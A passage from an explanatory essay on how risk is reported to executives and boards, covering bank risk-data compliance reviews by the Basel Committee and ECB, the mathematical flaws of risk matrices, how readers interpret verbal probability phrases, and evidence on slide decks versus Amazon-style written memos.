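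The Committee also says that directors must decide what they need to know and tell senior management when reports do not provide it, or when the balance between numbers and explanation is wrong. The bank should periodically ask them whether the reports are useful. Directors will find it harder to notice missing information than to complain that a paper is too long. The Committee partly addresses this by saying that the board should know the limitations of its reports, such as risks or subsidiaries that the figures leave out.

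The board and senior management set the **frequency** of reports according to how fast each risk can change. Banks should rehearse producing reports quickly, because executives may need some figures the same day in a crisis. **Distribution** means getting reports to the right people promptly and confidentially, and checking that they arrive. NASA failed to do this before the Challenger launch, and Aldrich and Moore never heard about the O-ring dispute.

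### Two banks out of 31

The Basel Committee has repeatedly reviewed banks' compliance with its principles, and its April 2020 review found that no bank fully complied. For its *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), national supervisors used information from June 2022 to rate 31 of the world's most important banks on each principle, from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully compliant). Only two banks fully complied with every principle, more than six years after the original deadline, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. The Committee still listed this review as current in August 2026.

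Full compliance by only two of 31 banks sounds worse than it is. Most banks scored 3 or 4 across the principles, and a 3 means that only minor work remains, but a single 3 keeps a bank from counting as fully compliant. If every bank had an 80% chance of a 4 on each of the 11 principles that apply to banks, and the ratings were independent, only about 9% of banks, or two or three out of 31, would get a 4 on all of them.

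Banks' ratings generally improved between 2017 and 2022, but the Basel Committee found that most of the clear progress came before 2019. After that, average ratings fell for governance, timeliness of data and accuracy of reports, and hardly changed for clarity. One bank dropped to a 1 on governance. Some of this decline may not be real, because supervisors in some countries had started inspecting banks more closely and the pandemic had exposed weaknesses they had previously missed.

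Banks tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for years while running long programmes to repair their data. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly, so they could treat the data problems as separate.

### Reports that took 40 working days

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's largest banks. In 2016 it began a review of risk reporting at 25 of them and found that none fully followed the Basel principles. According to the ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), supervisors found large errors in important risk ratios and limits. The errors came from faulty reconciliations, extensive manual adjustments, incomplete or inconsistent data, and weak checks. In many cases, banks took 40 working days or more to produce a monthly risk report.

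At that speed, directors would receive end-of-January figures in late March. JPMorgan's London traders tripled their portfolio in the first three months of 2012, so a report that slow would have shown January's positions only after most of the growth had happened. The ECB now says that a bank generally cannot react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days. A bank that just meets this standard still gives its directors figures that are about a month old.

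The guide covers seven areas, beginning with the duties of the "management body", which includes directors and top executives. Its members should make one or two executives responsible for risk data, take regular training, and regularly confirm that risk reports are meaningful and contribute to sound decisions. The other areas are the scope of the bank's data rules, who does what under them, common definitions, data quality, timeliness, and programmes to fix problems.

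One of the more useful requirements is that staff keep a register of data problems, with an estimate of how much the serious ones affect the bank's figures. They should also periodically tell the management body how data quality affects the measurement of risk. For the property developer, staff might note that the €1.2 billion excludes one subsidiary and could be €200 million too low. Directors would then have some idea of the error in the figure, which summaries usually leave out.

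### Why progress was slow

Large banks often run many separate, ageing computer systems. Several banks in the 2023 review lacked common data definitions and a complete record of where each figure came from, so their staff could not easily combine systems or trace mistakes. The Basel Committee describes one bank that mainly held group-level totals and realised only in recent crises that it also needed ready access to its exposure to each trading partner.

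Staff make up for poor systems by correcting and combining figures by hand. This can work for a routine monthly report, but during the pandemic supervisors wanted more detailed figures more often. Some banks went back to manual reporting, which they might not have been able to sustain. Manual work also creates errors, as it did in JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheets. The 2013 principles allow spreadsheets, but only with effective controls.

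Errors last longer when it is unclear who owns the data. A loan officer may enter a figure, the IT department may move it and the risk team may report it, and each can reasonably assume someone else is responsible for checking it. One bank in the Basel review dealt with this by giving data named owners. Anyone unsure what a figure meant could ask its owner, who also had to fix any problems. A committee chaired by the chief executive checked progress every month.

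The Basel Committee found that banks' programmes to improve risk reporting were often underfunded and too narrow, and that boards and senior managers paid them too little attention. New systems cost a lot upfront, while the benefit may be avoiding a later loss. The ECB adds that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses caused by poor data. Boards may be reluctant to pay for better reports partly because they haven't been told how much poor ones cost.

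Supervisors also put limited pressure on banks. According to the Basel review, they mostly sent follow-up letters or required independent reviews, and very rarely demanded extra capital or restricted a bank's business. Some countries never made the principles binding.

### Tougher enforcement, fewer findings

The ECB has since become stricter. In December 2024 its Supervisory Board approved a new way of monitoring risk reporting, which the ECB applied in 2025 to all the banks it directly supervises. Banks must set timetables with interim milestones for fixing their weaknesses. The ECB (2026) reported that it used stronger tools, based on its binding powers, where earlier measures had not worked in time. These tools can include recurring penalty payments.

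The same account describes gradual progress, with senior managers now responsible for risk reporting and important older problems on track to be fixed. But the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), from its annual review of banks, called progress "slow and insufficient" and again listed a lack of priority at board level among the causes. Risk data and reporting accounted for 20% of the new measures on governance and risk management that the ECB imposed in that review.

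Penalties might make banks act faster. In 2023 and 2024 the ECB issued 37 binding decisions on how banks manage climate and environmental risks, and in 31 of them it threatened daily penalties for missing a deadline. In the vast majority of cases, the bank complied early. But a bank can probably write a procedure for climate risk much faster than it can replace its computer systems.

The ECB is also trying to pursue fewer problems. At the end of 2025, banks had about 12,000 outstanding measures on all subjects, or around 100 per bank. In *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*, Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues (2026) announced that supervisors would start reviewing this backlog in October 2026 and could drop or simplify their follow-up of less important findings. Banks can already close low-severity measures without sending the ECB proof.

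This should leave bank boards with more time for serious problems, and risk reporting is still one of the ECB's priorities. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's plans for 2026 to 2028 include targeted on-site inspections of risk reporting. But data errors can look trivial when considered one at a time. An inspector who found that a subsidiary had misspelled a developer's name would probably not rate the finding as severe, even if the misspelling hid €400 million of the bank's exposure.

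### Do better reports lead to better decisions?

The Basel ratings mainly assess whether a bank can gather its data and produce sound reports. A bank with excellent systems can still make bad decisions, and the ratings cannot show whether a director understood a report or acted on it.

UBS counted many of its mortgage holdings as zero in VaR, so faster and more accurate reporting would only have produced the same zero sooner. A comprehensive report might have helped more because, under the principles, it should also cover the positions themselves. Better controls might have caught JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, but they would not have made staff act on the other warnings they received.

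Some supervisors also run "fire drills", in which a bank has to produce risk figures for a simulated crisis. The pandemic and the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily from several banks, tested the same ability in real crises. If a bank can't work out its total exposure until after a decision is due, executives can't use the total to make that decision. These tests are therefore good evidence that slow or incomplete reports can leave executives without the information they need, but much weaker evidence that executives use good reports well.

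In 2013 the Basel Committee said it expected the principles to make losses from weak risk management less likely and less severe. It also told supervisors to check whether the principles were achieving their aims. But its 2023 review does not compare the losses of banks with high and low ratings. The ECB says industry studies, such as those by McKinsey and Deloitte, have found economic benefits from more accurate data. Both firms advise banks, so they have an interest in finding such benefits. The Senior Supervisors Group's 2008 comparison did relate risk practices to losses, but only for 11 firms.

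Euro area banks have done well despite their poor risk reporting. On the ECB's scale from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), their average overall score improved to 2.5 in 2025, the best since 2016. Risk reports may matter less than supervisors think, but banks have also had strong profits and plenty of capital, which can hide weak reporting until a crisis comes.

Supervisors could test the link more directly with information they already have. They rated 30 large banks in 2019, two years before the collapse of Archegos cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion and some of its rivals very little. If the banks with better ratings had cut their exposure sooner, that would be useful evidence, although well-managed banks might have done so whatever the quality of their risk reports. The published ratings are anonymous, so outsiders cannot make this comparison or tell how supervisors had rated Credit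 Suisse's risk reports in June 2022, nine months before UBS took it over in an emergency rescue.

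## Risk matrices, colour codes and verbal ratings

Banks can express many of their risks in money. Organisations whose risks are harder to price often use a risk matrix instead, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Staff place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows how seriously to take it. The yellow mark beside the battery in the chief executive's briefing could easily have come from a risk matrix.

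### How a risk matrix works

Each axis of a risk matrix typically has three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. The bands can have numerical limits or just names, such as "remote" and "frequent". According to an oil industry article, JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means staff should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means they must reduce it. A colour therefore combines a measurement with a decision about how much risk to accept, and that decision may have been made years before the measurement.

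*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the five likelihood bands in Britain's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. If the battery maker used these bands, its measured failure rate of 3.3% would fall in the middle one, but the confidence interval, 0.4% to 11.5%, would span three. Severity is also hard to rate, because an overheated battery might ruin a shelf or kill a family. The analyst has to choose one cell of the matrix, so the chief executive sees a single dot that doesn't show the range of likelihoods or outcomes.

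Each cell covers a wide range of risks. The Ministry of Defence points out that if each band is ten times the one below it, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The top band often has no upper limit. JPT describes a matrix on which "catastrophic" losses start at $20 million, so a loss of $20 million gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

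Many companies number the likelihood and impact bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objects that the numbers only put the bands in order, as school grades do, so multiplying them is meaningless. On the National Risk Register's scale, a risk in likelihood band 4 is about 25 times as likely as one in band 2, but with the same impact, its score is only twice as high.

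### How a smaller risk can get a higher score

Take a five-by-five grid on which likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, in equal bands of 0.2. A severity of 1 is the worst loss the company can imagine, and the expected loss is likelihood times severity. The battery maker has two risks to rank:

| | Late deliveries | Factory fire |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.41 (band 3) | 0.19 (band 1) |
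| Severity | 0.41 (band 3) | 0.99 (band 5) |
| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss | 0.168 | 0.188 |

The matrix ranks late deliveries well above the fire, although the fire has the larger expected loss. Late deliveries are just inside the third band for both likelihood and severity, while the fire's likelihood is just below the second band. The error can be larger. A risk whose likelihood and severity are both 0.21 scores 4, and one with a likelihood of 0.19 and a severity of 0.59 scores 3, but the expected loss of the lower-scoring risk is two and a half times as large.

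The ranking also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the risks. If the company moved the boundary at 0.40 to 0.42, late deliveries would score 2 × 2 = 4, and the fire would come first. Some companies number the bands in reverse, so that 1 is the worst. With that numbering, late deliveries would still score 9 and the fire 5, but a lower score would mean a higher risk, so the fire would again come first.

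Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, whose research JPT summarises, examined both problems in the oil and gas industry. Of 30 papers that promoted risk matrices and showed one in use, five gave the worst band the lowest number and 25 gave it the highest. When the researchers varied the limits of the bands, the ranking of the risks changed under most scoring methods. They found no well-established rules for setting the limits, and many practitioners used the ones in their company's manual. They also found no published scientific study showing that matrices improved decisions about risk.

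Official standards can produce reversals too. In Krisper's example, based on a US military standard, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as "frequent", but the standard rates the first medium because an ounce is "negligible", and the second high because ten pounds is at least "marginal". Yet the first machine leaks 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

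### Cox's rules for the colours

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox used three conditions to study how far better colouring could prevent such mistakes. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains these conditions in detail.

"Weak consistency" requires every risk in a red cell to have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell. "Betweenness" requires a risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and severity to pass through another colour between green and red. "Consistent colouring" requires risks with equal expected loss to have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because the curves that join risks of equal expected loss cut across the cells, so Cox enforced it only for red and green.

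These conditions rule out almost every colouring. Suppose a three-by-three grid has a red cell directly above a green one, with the boundary at a likelihood of 0.33, and both cells cover severities from 0.67 to 1. A risk in the green cell with likelihood 0.32 and severity 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.32, while one in the red cell with likelihood 0.34 and severity 0.68 has an expected loss of only 0.23. A red cell can therefore never share an edge with a green one. The bottom row and left-hand column cannot contain red either, because their cells include risks with likelihoods or severities close to zero, which are smaller than some risks in the green corner cell.

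Cox proved that the bottom row and left-hand column must be entirely green, and that the row and column next to them cannot contain any red. There are 18,150 ways to colour a three-by-three grid using all of red, yellow and green, and only one meets the conditions. A four-by-four grid also has just one three-colour solution:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
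|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even this grid would be hard to recommend to a board. A 24% chance of the worst possible loss is green, while a risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.26 is yellow, although the yellow risk's expected loss is less than a third as large. Narrower bands at the bottom would help, but the lowest band starts at zero, so it will always mix trivial risks with more serious ones.

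The colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other is green. If risks were spread evenly over the four-by-four grid, about 22% of random pairs would have one red and one green risk. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, sometimes less than 10%. Most of the oil and gas papers did not colour their matrices consistently, and some had red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

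### Worse than a coin toss

Risk matrices are least reliable when more severe events are less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of a two-by-two grid, in which a risk is low if its likelihood and severity are both in the bottom half, high if both are in the top half, and medium otherwise.

Suppose the likelihood and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. One with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated low, although its expected loss is larger, at 0.14. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because the product is largest when the two numbers are nearly equal, and those risks are rated low because both numbers are below 0.5. A manager would do better to toss a coin, which would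 identify the larger risk half the time.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively related often, because organisations have worked to make the most serious events rare. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order. The researchers found a reversal only when they added invented infections that followed the trend in the real data. Two of these were rated yellow, although their calculated risks were well below that of a real virus rated green. They concluded that organisations should not abandon matrices wholesale and should use them "to inform, but not drive decision-making".

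The standard they used to judge the matrix is also open to question. They scored severity from 10 to 100,000 and multiplied it by frequency, which gave 90 for Epstein-Barr virus and 0.1 for HIV. A health board could reasonably refuse to treat Epstein-Barr as 900 times more important. Cox likewise assumes that expected loss is the right way to rank risks, and directors who especially fear disasters may disagree. Those directors would have even more reason to object to a matrix that ranks a factory fire below late deliveries.

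### How staff can shift a rating

A rating near a boundary can depend on a small judgement. In the car industry's safety standard, one exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. Krisper asks which level applies to a situation in between, such as one met six times a year. The choice can change the safety requirements, and Krisper says that dropping from the strictest class of requirements to the next halves the development effort.

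The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less attention from management. Staff can also lower a rating by splitting one risk into several. If the battery maker bought equally from five suppliers, the analyst could replace a 3% risk of overheating with five risks of 0.6%, each in a lower band. The board would see five reassuring entries and no total. A matrix also doesn't show the combined chance of risks that really are separate. If a company has 40 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of happening this year, the chance of at least one happening is 33%.

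There is less evidence on how professionals fill in matrices at work. Slides from INCOSE (2017), a society for systems engineers, describe 1,412 risk entries from two industry programmes and report biases in how staff judged both likelihood and consequence.

### Trials with readers

Even a sound matrix is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand matrices in two online randomised trials with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph. The main test had 18 questions on comparing risks, such as which of two flood defence projects had reduced a risk more.

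The first trial had 1,426 participants. Those who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read the paragraph averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only participants who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did significantly better than those who read the paragraph, and they averaged just 7.75.

The second trial, with 1,273 participants, tested different labels for the bands. Each band stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one before. Some participants saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the first set and 10.4 with the second. Everyone had been told about the fivefold steps, so the second set probably helped by keeping those steps visible. It also helped people reading plain text, so the gain did not depend on having a grid.

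The best design combined the new labels with growing cells and explanations printed along the axes. The Winton Centre's leaflet on the research, *The Risk Matrix*, reports that people got 11 of the 18 comparisons right with the redesigned matrix and 7 with the usual kind. That is a useful improvement, but people still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

The researchers interviewed professional risk managers when designing the trials, but did not recruit professionals as participants. In the second trial, the 359 people who said they were used to risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design. A company might therefore need to train experienced staff before changing its format. The trials did not test colours, which the researchers suggested for future experiments.

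### What readers think "unlikely" means

Many summaries leave out the grid and give only a verbal rating. AI companies do this too. Anthropic, for example, changed a risk rating from "very low" to "low". The most thorough research on such words concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports use a fixed list of phrases and include a table defining them.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each one, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought its authors meant. Some had no guide to the phrases, and others could open the IPCC's table at any time. Few in either group gave a range that fell entirely within the official one:

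| Phrase | Official meaning | Matched without the table | Matched with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 88% to 99% would fail it. But about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" completely outside the official one.

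A later study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the study collected almost 11,000 responses from the public, and that people in every sample read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. If executives read words the same way, they will underestimate dangers that their engineers call "very likely" and overestimate those called "very unlikely".

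People can also underestimate events described as unlikely. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people most often associated "unlikely" with outcomes that had never occurred. A director told that a fire is unlikely could therefore conclude that it will not happen.

The same phrase can also have different official meanings. "Very unlikely" means below 10% in an IPCC climate report but 5% to 20% in a US intelligence report. *Lost in translation?* compared how British and Chinese readers understood the IPCC's phrases, and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were further from the official meanings. This could matter to a multinational board.

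Professionals also interpret the same phrase differently. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts whose interpretations of "serious possibility" ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. Weather forecasters learn to attach set numbers to set phrases, but research cited in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found that their interpretations still varied just as much when the context changed.

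People rarely notice these disagreements, because each assumes that everyone else understands the word the same way. When the worldwide study came out, Verma, Howgego and Padma asked IPCC authors about it. One, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the phrases. He said policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had "raised any serious objection". But readers who had misunderstood a phrase without realising it would not have objected.

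### The case for matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly value them for sorting risks and starting discussions. The Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project to decide which risks need detailed analysis, and later to decide which ones to report to senior managers, so that they don't have to deal with too many minor ones. It says a matrix should not be the only method for assessing a complex or high-consequence risk. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused and prompts robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, but he also says that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

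Risk matrices are a reasonable way to sort hazards. Cox's conditions allow a matrix to separate its largest risks from its smallest, and a team with 200 hazards and one afternoon needs a quick first sort. The argument that matrices prompt discussion is weaker when the matrix goes to a board. The engineers in the workshop hear why someone wanted to rate the battery red and why the group settled on yellow, but the directors see only the yellow rating.

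After Bratvold presented his criticisms at a conference, people from the industry replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. He answered that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Sutherland's trials offer limited support for the industry view. In the second trial, readers scored 14.0 out of 24 with a standard matrix and 12.9 with text, though this combined score included easier questions.

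### Changes that help

The best-supported remedy is to put the numbers next to the word every time it appears. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, to read statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. One group saw only the words, a second could click to open a table of meanings, a third could hover over a phrase to see its numerical range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

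The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. The table and the hovering text made little difference, probably because many people didn't use them. In an earlier survey by Budescu's team, participants opened the table only one time in eight. A glossary at the back of a board pack would probably help no more than the table did.

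Even when the sentence included the range, the overlap was well below 100%. Participants only had to say what the sentence was intended to mean, so the study cannot show whether they would have made better decisions.

The order of the words and numbers may matter too. In one experiment described in the European guidance, people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" still leaned towards the most extreme outcomes, but those who read "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. Budescu recommends bands that do not overlap and fit how people already use the words. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Bands based on American readers' own usage matched about 40% of British and Australian readings of IPCC sentences, compared with 26% for the official bands. Budescu would also let authors give a narrower range when the evidence supports one.

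The trials support labelling matrices with numbers that grow with the scale, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The Ministry of Defence suggests showing uncertainty with error bars instead of a single dot, which it says can help senior managers. On the battery maker's grid, a bar from 0.4% to 11.5% would cross three bands, so the chief executive would see at once that the rating was not settled. Sutherland and colleagues did not test error bars, and listed how to display uncertainty as another subject for research.

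Krisper would replace the matrix with a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. To draw it, analysts estimate a range for each input and simulate many possible outcomes. Value-at-Risk is a single point on such a curve, so the full curve would also show how bad the worst 1% of cases could be. The inputs may still be guesses, though, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident. Readers could find that overconfidence harder to notice in a precise-looking curve than in a coloured square.

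One way to deal with this is to rate the evidence separately from the risk. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a probability or a range of probabilities, and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. They also propose a standard report card for AI risks, but say researchers still need to test whether it is useful. For the battery, an entry that takes up little more room than the yellow mark might read: "0.4% to 11.5% chance of overheating in fast charging at −10 °C. Weak evidence: 60 batteries tested, none at −20 °C."

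## Slide decks compared with written memos

Executives usually see a risk rating, such as a colour or the word "unlikely", in a longer document. In many companies this is a slide deck, which a presenter talks through in a meeting and which often goes into the board pack too. Some companies, most famously Amazon, use a memo in full sentences instead. Supporters of memos argue that sentences preserve reasoning that bullet points lose, and that writing them forces authors to think.

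### Tufte's case against slides

In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), Edward Tufte extended his criticism of the Columbia slides to slides in general, beginning with how little information they hold. Among 1,460 text-only slides from presentations that ranked highly in Google searches, the median slide had 40 words, or about eight seconds of silent reading. In textbooks on PowerPoint, the median was 15 words. Graphs in those textbooks showed about 12 numbers each, compared with 120 in the New York Times and more than 1,000 in the journal Science.

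Each slide holds little information, so presenters need many of them, and the audience sees them one at a time, which makes evidence hard to compare. Tufte's example is a table of deaths in London, published in 1662, with 1,855 counts. Anyone holding the table can compare any of the roughly 1.7 million pairs of counts. At 12 numbers per slide, the same data would fill 155 slides, and only about 6 in 1,000 of those pairs would appear on the same slide.

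His second complaint is that bullet points drop the links between claims. He cites a 1998 study of business plans by Gordon Shaw, Robert Brown and Philip Bromiley, who pointed out that a list can show order, priority or membership of a group, but not cause. One typical plan aimed to increase market share by 25% and profits by 30%, and to introduce ten new products a year. The company might expect new products to win market share and so raise profits, or it might plan to spend its existing profits on advertising and new products to gain market share. Because the list doesn't show which, a board that approved it would not know the company's strategy.

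The battery finding has the same problem as a list:

> - Two of 60 batteries overheated at −10 °C
> - Both came from one supplier's batch
> - No test at −20 °C

In sentences, the author has to commit to how these facts are related:

> Two of 60 batteries overheated at −10 °C. Both came from one supplier's batch, so we suspect a manufacturing fault. But if the fault is in our design, more batteries may overheat at −20 °C, which we have not tested.

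The second version is about 40 words long, so it would fit on the typical slide Tufte describes. The reasoning is lost here because of the bullets, not the size of the slide.

Tufte also objected to nested bullets because a presenter can put a crucial caveat several levels down in small type, as Boeing's engineers did during Columbia's flight. Every text slide in Boeing's reports had four to six levels. About 90% of the several hundred e-mails that NASA engineers wrote about the possible damage used ordinary paragraphs, so the subject did not require so many levels. Tufte's complaint about slides with too little content hardly applies to the Boeing slides, which were unusually wordy, with a median of 97 words.

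The Columbia investigators shared some of Tufte's frustration. They were surprised that NASA officials kept giving them slides instead of technical reports, and called the practice "endemic". They had no comparable agency that used written reports to compare NASA with, so their experience was not a clean test of slides against other methods. Tufte nevertheless called it "a fairly clean test" when a visitor to his website asked for scientific comparisons of PowerPoint with other methods. His word counts are also limited as evidence, because they leave out everything the presenters said aloud.

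### Slides for listeners and documents for readers

The design researcher Don Norman wrote *In Defense of PowerPoint* in reply, arguing that Tufte had confused listeners with readers. A reader can study a dense table for an hour, but a listener who stops to work it out misses what the speaker says next. Norman wrote that he could barely read the 1662 table even in a chair with good light. He thought the Boeing slide needed less text and that it faithfully reflected the engineers' conclusions. He disclosed that Microsoft, which makes PowerPoint, was a client.

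Norman blamed bad presentations on presenters, who had bored audiences long before PowerPoint. Tufte answered that some tools are worse than others. If tools made no difference, he argued, nearly all PowerPoint users would have to be poor thinkers and nearly all users of other methods good ones. But people may also choose slides when they have less to say, and Tufte himself found that the emptiest slides came from educational administrators.

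Norman and Tufte agree more than their tone suggests, since both would give the audience a handout. Norman would have speakers prepare a detailed one along with private notes and a few simple slides, while Tufte would use a handout instead of slides in serious presentations. Neither would want a deck to double as a report, but a deck in a board pack has to, because directors read it days before the meeting with nobody there to explain it. If the author adds enough text for them to follow it, the slides become too dense to present. A company that wants both a talk and a record therefore has to prepare two documents.

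If Norman is right about the Boeing slide, a memo from the same engineers would have been just as reassuring, unless writing it had changed their minds. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, claims roughly that writing a memo can have this effect.

### Amazon's six-page memos

On 9 June 2004, Bezos sent his senior team, known as the S-Team, an e-mail headed "No powerpoint presentations from now on at steam". Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed* reproduces the text. A copy of the header in Amazon Chronicles' *Working Backwards* includes "Re:" in the subject line, so Bezos was probably explaining a ban he had already announced.

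Jeff Bezos wanted memos written as "well structured, narrative text" and said that a list of bullet points in a Word file would be just as bad as PowerPoint. He wrote that a four-page memo is harder to write than a 20-page deck because its structure forces the author to work out which ideas matter most and how they are related. He thought PowerPoint somehow gave people "permission to gloss over ideas".

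At Amazon, everyone in a meeting spends about the first 20 minutes reading a memo of four to six pages before questioning the presenter, according to Business Insider. In his 2017 shareholder letter, *To our shareowners*, Jeff Bezos gave the length as six pages and compared the silent reading to a "study hall."

Having executives read a memo silently in the meeting keeps them from skipping it, which better writing cannot do. But it takes a lot of time. At 20 minutes each, memos on the 14 items in the battery maker's half-hour briefing would take four hours and 40 minutes to read, not counting time for questions. A company that adopts the practice has to bring fewer decisions to each meeting or hold longer meetings.

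Good memos also take a long time to write. Bezos told shareholders that the quality of Amazon's memos "varies widely", mainly because authors expect to finish in a day or two when a great memo might take a week or more. The best authors rewrite their drafts, ask colleagues to improve them, and leave them for a couple of days before editing again. He thought it would be extremely hard to write down what makes a memo great, although readers tend to recognise one. Another company would therefore struggle to copy the standard from written instructions.

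Practitioners make similar arguments. ExP Platform's *Narrative not PowerPoint* observes that a speaker can "wing it" when explaining a bullet point, whereas a complete sentence takes more thought. Teams that write a memo together also have to either agree in advance on how to describe the problem or set out their differing opinions. They rarely set out differing opinions, because failing to agree on the wording makes them look immature.

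That pressure could also hide disagreement that the reader needs to know about. Amazon's memos traditionally carry no authors' names and come from the whole team. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol also sent NASA a single agreed position in writing, which didn't mention that its engineers still opposed the launch.

The evidence for Amazon's memos is testimony from one very successful firm, and most of it comes from the man who introduced them. Amazon might have done equally well with slides, and companies that tried memos and failed are less likely to write about it. Amazon's experience is also not independent support for Tufte's theory. A book by the Amazon leaders Colin Bryar and Bill Carr credits his method for the switch to memos, according to Tufte (2022) in *Edward Tufte presentation method caused Jeff Bezos, Amazon, AWS to throw out* PowerPoint. Amazon's ban on slides has since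 loosened. Fortune (2024) interviewed two dozen current and recently departed executives and managers and reported that slide presentations "now pop up occasionally" at the company.

Even if the memos improve Amazon's decisions, the testimony cannot show why. The benefit might come from full sentences, from a week of redrafting, or from 20 minutes of everyone reading the same thing. A company that simply banned slides would get the full sentences but not the redrafting or the shared reading time.

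### Experiments on presentation format

In *Does a presentation’s medium affect its message?*, Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017) randomly assigned 146 people to present with PowerPoint, with Prezi, or with no visual aids. Prezi is software that zooms and pans around one large canvas instead of showing separate slides. The presenters, who were mostly students, spent half an hour studying a business case and 45 minutes preparing. They then had about five minutes to persuade the board of a clothing company to sell its products through a chain of shops. Another 153 people played the board members over Skype.

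The audience gave PowerPoint and plain speech almost identical ratings for effectiveness, about 2.65 out of 5, and gave Prezi about 3.3. In a second experiment, 1,069 people online played executives of the same company. Each watched one recorded presentation or an unrelated video, then decided whether to accept the offer:

| What participants watched | Share who accepted the offer |
|---|---|
| Prezi presentation | 53.7% |
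| PowerPoint presentation | 49.8% |
| Speech without visual aids | 45.5% |
| Unrelated video | 37.5% |

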